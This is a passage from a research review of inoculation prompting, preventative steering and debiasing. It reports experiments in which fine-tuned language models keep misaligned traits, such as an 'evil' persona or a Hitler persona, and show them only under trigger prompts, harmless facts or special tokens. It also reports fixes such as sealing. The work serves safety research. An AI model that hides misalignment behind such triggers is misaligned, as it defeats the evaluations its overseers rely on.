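If steering works by overcompensation, it should be able to take a trait below its starting level, and several results fit this prediction. After training with the vector, Grant and colleagues removed the vector and measured how far the model's activations on the "evil" data pointed along the "evil" direction. Compared with the original model, the activations had moved 7.0 units away from the trait. Ordinary training moved them 5.7 units towards it, and training with prompts moved them 2.2 units towards it.

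The change in the gradient during training supports the same conclusion. With the vector in place, the cosine moved toward zero, from −0.023 to −0.004, as the model adjusted to the vector. When Grant and colleagues left the vector out of the measurement, the cosine grew from +0.012 to +0.031. The weights had come to fit the data with the vector present, so removing it left the activations too far from the trait to fit the data.

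Optimism scores show the effect in a model's behaviour. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 78, and training on optimistic answers raised this to 89. Inoculation prompts held the score at 79, but preventative steering lowered it to 68, below where it started.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, found something similar with data that don't teach a trait. They fine-tuned the same model on correct medical answers while adding vectors for sycophancy and hallucination. The original model showed a little of each trait, and steering brought both close to zero, even though the data created no pressure towards either trait for steering to relieve.

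The clearest test starts with a model that has already learned the trait. Grant and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the malicious answers without protection, which gave it an "evil" score of 92, and then trained it again on the same data. The second round of training reduced the score by these amounts, compared with a second round without protection:

| Added during the second round | Reduction in "evil" score |
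|---|---|
| Vector, strength 0.5 | 8.9 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 61.0 |
| Vector, strength 9 | 88.4 |
| Three prompts | 0.7 |
| Any number of prompts from one to ten | At most 1.6 |

At each strength, steering removed almost as much of the existing trait as it would have prevented a fresh model from learning. The trait's final level depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on whether the model already had the trait.

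Prompts do slightly better when the trait is weaker. Grant and colleagues trained another model on milder "evil" data, and it scored 34. Further training lowered the score to 30 with no protection and to about 26 with a single fixed prompt. Steering lowered it to 2.

The difference plausibly comes from the loss. Once a model has the trait, it already assigns high probability to malicious answers, so training on them no longer pushes it towards the trait. On the milder data, the gradient cosine was +0.014 for the original model and −0.004 for the model already trained on that data. A prompt that works by making the answers more probable then has little effect. A vector changes the activations however probable the answers are, so it creates its own push.

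### Evidence against a simple story

To test whether the push along the trait direction causes the protection, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient itself. At every layer and every token, they forced its component along the "evil" vector to point away from the trait, forced it to point towards the trait, or removed it. These are the "evil" scores after one pass through the data, so they aren't comparable with the earlier scores from three passes:

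| Protection | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from the trait | Forced towards the trait | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Vector | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

The second and third columns of scores show that the direction of the push matters. Forcing the push away from the trait keeps the model from learning it, even without a vector. Forcing the push towards the trait overrides both kinds of protection, and a model trained on harmless answers scored 98 for "evil" this way. The same changes along a random direction made almost no difference to unprotected training.

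But the last column shows that the push can't be the full explanation. Removing the component weakens steering's protection, but the score of 43 is still less than half the unprotected score. Removing it doesn't weaken the prompts' protection at all. An unprotected model also learns the trait just as well without this component, so there must be other ways to learn it. The prompts bring the cosine close to zero, but that can't be how they protect the model, because setting the component to exactly zero doesn't protect it by itself.

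These manipulations are also crude. Forcing the push towards the trait made the unprotected model's answers much less coherent, and forcing it away for three passes instead of one turned them into nonsense. The experiment supports a conclusion about direction but gives little evidence of how large the effect is in normal steering.

Two measurements from the main experiment point to the same conclusion. Less than 8% of the vector's change to the gradient, measured by squared length, lies along the "evil" direction. The steered model also still scored 33 for "evil", although its activations pointed *less* in the "evil" direction than those of the original model, which scored 0. It had evidently learned part of the trait in a form that the vector didn't cover.

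The size of the shift in the cosine doesn't predict how well a method protects either. Grant and colleagues repeated the measurements with seven traits on Qwen2.5-7B and with "evil" on three other models, choosing matched strengths where they could. Steering shifted the cosine further than prompts did for every trait except Spanish, but it often protected less:

- For hallucination, the shift from steering was almost 16 times the shift from prompts. Steering lowered the trait only from 99 to 86, while prompts lowered it to 61.
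- On Llama 3.1 8B, the "evil" score was 56 after steering and 1 after inoculation with a single prompt.
- For Spanish, the vector barely changed the cosine at the strength they used, yet it blocked the trait completely.

The cosine is more useful as a rough check on a vector before training. It correctly predicted that an "evil" vector would partly protect against sycophancy but a sycophancy vector would do little against "evil". On Qwen3-4B, it correctly predicted that steering would work for talking like a pirate and fail for hallucination.

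The pirate experiment also weakens the idea that an absorber must visibly supply the trait. Adding the vector to the untrained model at a strength of 3 produced almost no pirate speech (a score of 0.1). Adding it at the same strength during training lowered the score after training from 95 to 2.5. Like some inoculation prompts, the vector may have made the trait more likely without making it visible.

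Finally, Grant and colleagues tried to turn the prompts into vectors by measuring the average change that the "evil" prompts cause in each layer's activations, then adding those changes at all layers. This protected the model even better than the prompts did, with an "evil" score of 13. But the resulting gradient was less similar to the gradient under the prompts (an average cosine of 0.43) than the unprotected gradient was (0.67). A prompt's effect varies with the context, and a fixed vector can't reproduce that. This is only one way to construct the vectors, though, and another might come closer.

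### What else gets blocked

An absorber that affected only the unwanted trait would let the model learn everything else in the data. When trained on a version of the "evil" data written in capitals, an unprotected model used capitals for 99% of its letters. This fell to 51% with the vector at a strength of 2, and to 55% with three prompts. Stronger protection reduced capitals further. At a vector strength of 3, the model used capitals for about 12% of its letters and still had an "evil" score of 18. A single fixed prompt reduced the "evil" score to 2 and capitals to 2%.

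Prompts can also block traits that they don't mention. With a single prompt asking for capitals, the model learned only 18% of the "evil" score it would otherwise have learned. This effect depends heavily on the details of training. With Tan and colleagues' recipe, which computes the loss on the answers only and uses a smaller adapter and a higher learning rate, the model learned 79% of the score under the same prompt. This difference may explain why they found inoculation to be more selective.

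Grant and colleagues also reran Tan and colleagues' experiment on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With the original recipe and translated answers, the Spanish prompt blocked Spanish and let the model learn 98% of the capitalization. With Grant and colleagues' own recipe, the model learned only 35% of it. Under the original recipe, a prompt about capital letters also blocked most of the Spanish, which contradicts what Tan and colleagues reported for the same model. Grant and colleagues could not explain the difference.

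Preventative steering can also impair learning on a harmless task. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more, perhaps because a model can't distinguish new facts from invented ones when its earlier training included neither. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model instead left accuracy at only 37%.

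In the experiments of Kaczér and colleagues, steering did not clearly hurt performance on two harmless tasks, arithmetic with redefined symbols and questions in Faroese, but it severely hurt performance in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model normally improved from 66% to 91% on school maths problems. With an "evil" vector at strength 1 it stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. With an inoculation prompt it still reached 91%. The experiment was small, with 100 test problems and three runs per method, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

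Side effects on safety are harder to notice, because general knowledge and coherence can still look normal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* measured them for sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models. Its tests included HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The table compares fine-tuning without steering to fine-tuning at a vector strength of 3. Without steering, every model had a trait level of at least 89%.

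| Model | Vector | Harmful requests that succeed, without and with steering (%) | Trait with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61, 22 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72, 4 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91, 6 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8, 12 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20, 14 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48, 48 | 76 |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. One possible reason is that the vector separates fabricated answers from admissions of ignorance, so it may partly represent willingness to answer. Pushing against it would then make the model decline more requests, including harmful ones.

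In this case the side effect was mostly welcome. The hallucination data had badly weakened the models' refusals, and steering may largely have undone that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the safety tests gave mixed results. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result did not change, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance. A developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have missed even the largest differences.

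## Is the shortcut or trait gone from the trained model?

The shortcut or trait usually remains in the trained model. A debiased classifier relies less on the shortcut, but its internal representations often encode the shortcut more clearly than those of an ordinary classifier. An inoculated language model rarely shows the unwanted trait by default, but some prompts bring it back.

The evidence for these two findings comes from different kinds of test. Researchers tested debiased classifiers with *probes*, which can detect information about a feature even if the model doesn't use it. They mostly tested inoculated models with new prompts, which shows how a model behaves but not what it has stored.

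### Probing debiased classifiers

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER with several debiasing methods. BERT turns each sentence pair into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a label. They removed the final layer and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the shortcut from the list. One probe was trained to detect whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, and another whether the hypothesis contained a negation. Half of the examples had the feature.

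A probe with enough data may eventually find even a faint trace of a feature, so Mendelson and Belinkov also measured how quickly it learned:

1. Count one bit for each example in the first 2% of the data, the cost of guessing between two answers.
2. Train the probe on those examples and let it predict the next batch. For each example, add −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Retrain the probe on all the data so far, predict the next batch, and repeat until the data run out.

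The result is a total cost in bits, L. Guessing throughout would cost one bit for each of the N examples, so the *compression* is

C = N / L

A compression of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing, and a higher value means the feature is easier to extract. The overlap test on MNLI had 18,542 training examples, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and a compression of 4.9 to about 3,800 bits.

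The table shows some of the results for word overlap on MNLI. In the last three rows, the bias-only model and the main model were trained together. The last column gives accuracy on HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailed.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 77.4 | Not tested |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
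| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Product of experts, small network | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Debiased focal loss, small network | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

On MNLI, every debiasing method improved the model's performance on these HANS pairs and made overlap easier to extract. Strengthening the debiased focal loss by raising its exponent from 1 to 4 made overlap even easier to extract.

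Debiasing often makes a shortcut easier to extract from the model, but not always. For negation, the product of experts raised compression from 3.5 to 5.2 on SNLI but only from 2.97 to 3.00 on FEVER, well within the variation between runs. For overlap on SNLI, two methods improved HANS accuracy while lowering compression. Mendelson and Belinkov compared seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, and in six of them the models that generalised better also had a more extractable shortcut, though each correlation rests on only six to eight models. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the test and found that every debiasing method except its own made several shortcuts easier to extract, so the increase is avoidable.

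### Why would debiasing make a shortcut clearer?

Mendelson and Belinkov do not test what causes this, but the gradients of a product of experts suggest an explanation. Training gives the most weight to examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong. Detecting the shortcut helps the main model get those examples right, because it can then analyse the pair more closely. Detection matters even more for a main model that overcompensates, because it can't shift its prediction away from the shortcut's answer without detecting the shortcut.

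A general improvement in BERT's representations is a less likely explanation. Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is plural, and debiasing hardly changed how easy these were to extract.

A shortcut that can still be extracted from a model's representations is not necessarily a fault. The model has to represent the word "nobody" to interpret a sentence that contains it, and debiasing only needs to change how the word affects the model's prediction. But if a developer later trained a new final layer on the same representations, the model might relearn the shortcut.

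### Prompts that bring a trait back

Tan and colleagues tested their inoculated insecure-code models with various system prompts. The models behaved well with no system prompt or with a standard one about being helpful. Prompts that called the model evil easily brought the misalignment back. Surprisingly, prompts that only mentioned writing code also brought it back, though less strongly, and this included a prompt that told the model it writes *secure* code. They say this leakage distinguishes inoculation from unlearning.

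In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight GPT-4.1 models, all inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt. System prompts instructing the models to be honest or truthful led to misaligned answers, and prompts encouraging political incorrectness led to more. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code, so the misalignment must come from the inoculated training.

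They also used a dataset that gives a model a Hitler persona, with 90 answers that match Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the tests also included. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with a prompt about role-playing an unexpected character almost eliminated this in nine of ten models. With the inoculation prompt added back, the rate in those nine was close to 100%, higher than in the models trained without inoculation. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that only shared a few words with the original. The same prompt could produce rates from 0% to 90% in different training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

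Other remedies can also leave the trait in the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time by default. When they asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25%.

To approximate reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. They discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the model still had something to learn. After training, the model gave misaligned answers 12% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 22% when the training answers came from another model. Similar prompts no longer had any effect.

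In another comparison, the inoculation prompt had a larger effect when the loss on the training data was higher. This fits the absorption account, because the model has more to learn when the prompt explains less of the data. Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18% in an earlier experiment without reasoning and 3% with it. But it was 6% when the answers kept only empty reasoning markers, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the drop.

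### How much of this would the prompt cause anyway?

A prompt that asks for evil answers can make an ordinary model misbehave, so a trait that returns under such a prompt may not have been hidden in the model. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment rather than removing it* (2026), a forum post, checks this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with either the evil-assistant prompt or one of three harmless facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." The table shows how often the models then gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions.

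| Training prompt | Without the prompt (%) | With the prompt (%) | Original model with the same prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil assistant | 0.0 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| Harmless facts | 0.4 | 22.6 | 0.2 |

The evil-assistant prompt had about the same effect on the inoculated model as on the original one, so its result isn't evidence of hidden misalignment. But the harmless facts had become triggers, as had other facts that the model never saw in training. None of these facts made the original model misbehave. This kind of trigger is worrying because ordinary system prompts often contain facts, such as today's date.

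The post also compares the models' activations. It subtracts the original model's average activations from those of a model trained on the bad advice without protection, then measures how far each inoculated model moved along this direction. Without the training prompt, the models trained with an evil or a harmless prompt were further from the unprotected model than a model trained on *correct* medical advice was. With the training prompt restored, both were about halfway between the correct-advice model and the unprotected one. The inoculated models had evidently learned something that was inactive without the training prompt.

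On this measurement, the model trained on correct advice also moved 61% of the way from the original model to the unprotected one, so much of the direction represents medical fine-tuning in general. The measurement is also not a probe in Mendelson and Belinkov's sense, and the post covers one model and one dataset. But the behavioural result for the harmless facts does not depend on the direction.

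### Conditionalization

Harmless facts can protect a model through conditionalization because they are present throughout training and absent afterwards. Ideal inoculation would weaken only the trait the prompt describes, but conditionalization can weaken wanted traits too.

Riché and Warncke replicated and extended seven experiments, adding prompts unrelated to the task, such as a fact about honey or Venus. In five of the seven, these prompts suppressed some of the traits in the data. In the experiment on Spanish and capital letters, they made the traits generalise more, and the results of a coding experiment were inconclusive. The effect also varied by trait, as when an unrelated chess-player persona reduced the broad misalignment from bad medical advice but not the bad advice itself. Grant and colleagues, by contrast, found that neutral prompts barely protected against "evil" data.

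Rewording the inoculation prompt should reduce conditionalization, because the model then has no fixed wording to learn. When the training answers were in French and capital letters, a single inoculation prompt against capitals also suppressed almost all the French. With thousands of rewordings of that prompt, the model learned French and still avoided capitals. In most other experiments, however, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait, and for insecure code it removed the protection against misalignment entirely.

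In the forum post, misalignment on 41 questions unrelated to medicine was 37% without protection, 4% with the fixed evil-assistant prompt, 17% with 2,500 rewordings of it and 14% with the harmless facts. The rewordings supply the same trait as the fixed prompt but worked less well, which suggests that supplying the trait isn't all that matters. But rewording may also weaken inoculation itself, for example by making the model slower to connect the trait with the prompt, so the difference doesn't measure conditionalization precisely.

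Riché and Warncke also warn about prompts that describe everything in the training answers. If a prompt makes the model give exactly those answers from the start, the loss can hardly fall, and the model learns almost none of the wanted or unwanted traits. A bias-only model that solves the whole task causes the same failure in a product of experts.

They still think successful inoculation mostly affects the unwanted trait, but they think this happens through a selective kind of conditionalization, in which the model quickly ties the trait to the prompt and then has little need to learn it in general. If so, the trait's return with the prompt is part of how the method works. Their experiments used small models and one training run per condition, so they can't determine how much of the protection comes from each effect.

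Models can learn to tie a trait to a trigger without seeing harmless examples for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that three models trained only on harmful examples with a trigger still showed much of their misalignment only when the trigger was present.

### Predicting which prompts will work

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will bring a trait back, so Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues compared prompts by the activations they produce in the model (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*). For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token before the model answers and computed their cosine similarity with the average over the inoculated training examples. They then tested how well this similarity predicted how strongly each prompt triggered the trait.

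The table gives the rank correlations. "Text similarity" is how close a prompt is to the inoculation prompt, measured with a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.

| Suppressed behaviour | Model | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from bad advice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment from bad advice | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
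| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity fails for capital letters partly because the test includes a prompt that forbids capitals, which closely resembles the inoculation prompt, and one that asks for a town crier's announcement, which doesn't resemble it but may still suggest capitals. Kwon and colleagues used whichever layer gave the highest correlation, which may make internal similarity look somewhat better than it is. A developer could use the method to choose which prompts to test first, but it can't find triggers that nobody has thought of.

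### What a user can put back

No input can restore a bias-only model, a steering vector or an adapter once the developer discards it, which may be why plain inoculation adapters left so few triggers. An inoculation prompt is ordinary text, so a user can type it or other text with a similar effect on the model.

The standard tests favour inoculation. Every HANS pair contains the overlap shortcut, so a debiased model is always tested with the shortcut present. The default test of an inoculated model omits the inoculation prompt, the context in which the trait is most likely to appear. A low trait rate on that test is therefore weaker evidence that the trait is gone than a good HANS score is that the shortcut is gone. A fairer comparison would test the inoculated model with cues from training.

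One solution is to replace the typed prompt with a special token that users can't enter. Africa and Holmes trained such a token and compared it with stratified inoculation prompting on tasks that cause emergent misalignment. When a user typed the trait's English label, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after stratified inoculation, but at most 8% were with the trained token. Without the label, the two methods had about the same rate of misaligned answers. With the token, Qwen and Gemma kept the wanted trait, but OLMo lost part of it.

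A special token doesn't always contain the trait so well. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a token that marks a "quarantine" environment. Mentioning quarantine in ordinary words raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions and from 0.17 to 0.37 on another. Mentioning a sandbox or a simulation also raised the rate.

### Showing the model where the trait belongs

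*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues) attributes both leakage and the loss of wanted traits to a lack of contrast. If every example has the same prompt, nothing in the data shows which trait should depend on it. The paper introduces stratified inoculation prompting, which provides this contrast through clean examples that show only the wanted trait.

Their main version trains on 5,000 examples. Of these, 3,750 show both traits and carry the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 are clean and consist of only 250 distinct examples, repeated. The clean examples carry four kinds of prompt: neutral instructions, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite of the trait, and explicit instructions to ignore the inoculation prompt.

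Averaged over five pairs of traits, leakage fell to about the level of a model trained only on clean data, and the model kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation. In a later version of the work, leakage was lower than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and clearly lower in 33. Prompt variety matters. When all the clean examples had the same neutral prompt, the model recovered the wanted trait but leakage fell only modestly.

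In practice, a developer has to identify the clean examples, and should give the inoculation prompt to any example they are unsure about. Giving the prompt to a clean example does little harm, but treating a contaminated example as clean trains the model to show the trait under ordinary prompts, and enough of these mistakes cancel the benefit of inoculation.

The trait still returns under the exact inoculation prompt. In the experiment with French and capitals, the capitals score was 91 out of 100 under that prompt but 14 under other requests for capitals. Such a narrow trigger is an improvement for a harmful trait, but a user who wants capitals would find the model unhelpful.

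Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to limit the remaining trigger. *Dilution* adds the inoculation prompt to some clean examples, which weakens its link to the trait without increasing leakage elsewhere. *Password-locking* adds a rare token, the password, to the prompt on contaminated examples, while clean examples get a wrong password or none. The trait then depends mostly on the correct password, which a developer can block. In some experiments the password brought back part of the trait even with a neutral prompt, so blocking it is essential. None of these experiments tested whether the narrower trigger survives later reinforcement learning.

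### Sealing the leak

Gautam and Shah (2026) instead train the inoculated model to ignore its trigger. They use *consistency training*, which teaches a model to answer a question in the same way whether or not the prompt contains some extra text:

1. Collect about 200 answers from the inoculated model without the inoculation prompt.
2. Put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions.
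3. Train the model for one pass to give its original answers to these prompts.

They tested sealing on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which they had first inoculated and trained on dangerous sports advice. Before sealing, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time. Sealing reduced that rate by 96% to 100%. It also worked on financial and medical advice. Training instead on 200 ordinary instructions and answers helped only partly, so the benefit doesn't come only from further training.

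Sealing also worked for prompts that were not used in the sealing itself. Gautam and Shah tried 17 prompts, including rewordings of the inoculation prompt and personas that only hinted at the trait. For sports advice, each reworded or indirect prompt produced misalignment at most 3% of the time. Rates fell to at most 4% for medical advice and 2% for financial advice, except under the strongest prompts asking for a malicious assistant. Some of the misalignment under those prompts may come from the model simply following the prompt, as the original Qwen model did in the forum post.

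The sealing experiments measured only the models' answers, so it is still unknown whether the trait becomes harder or easier to find inside a sealed model. Consistency training acts on outputs, as debiasing does, and a model may need to recognise the inoculation prompt in order to ignore it. A probe like Mendelson and Belinkov's could help answer the question.
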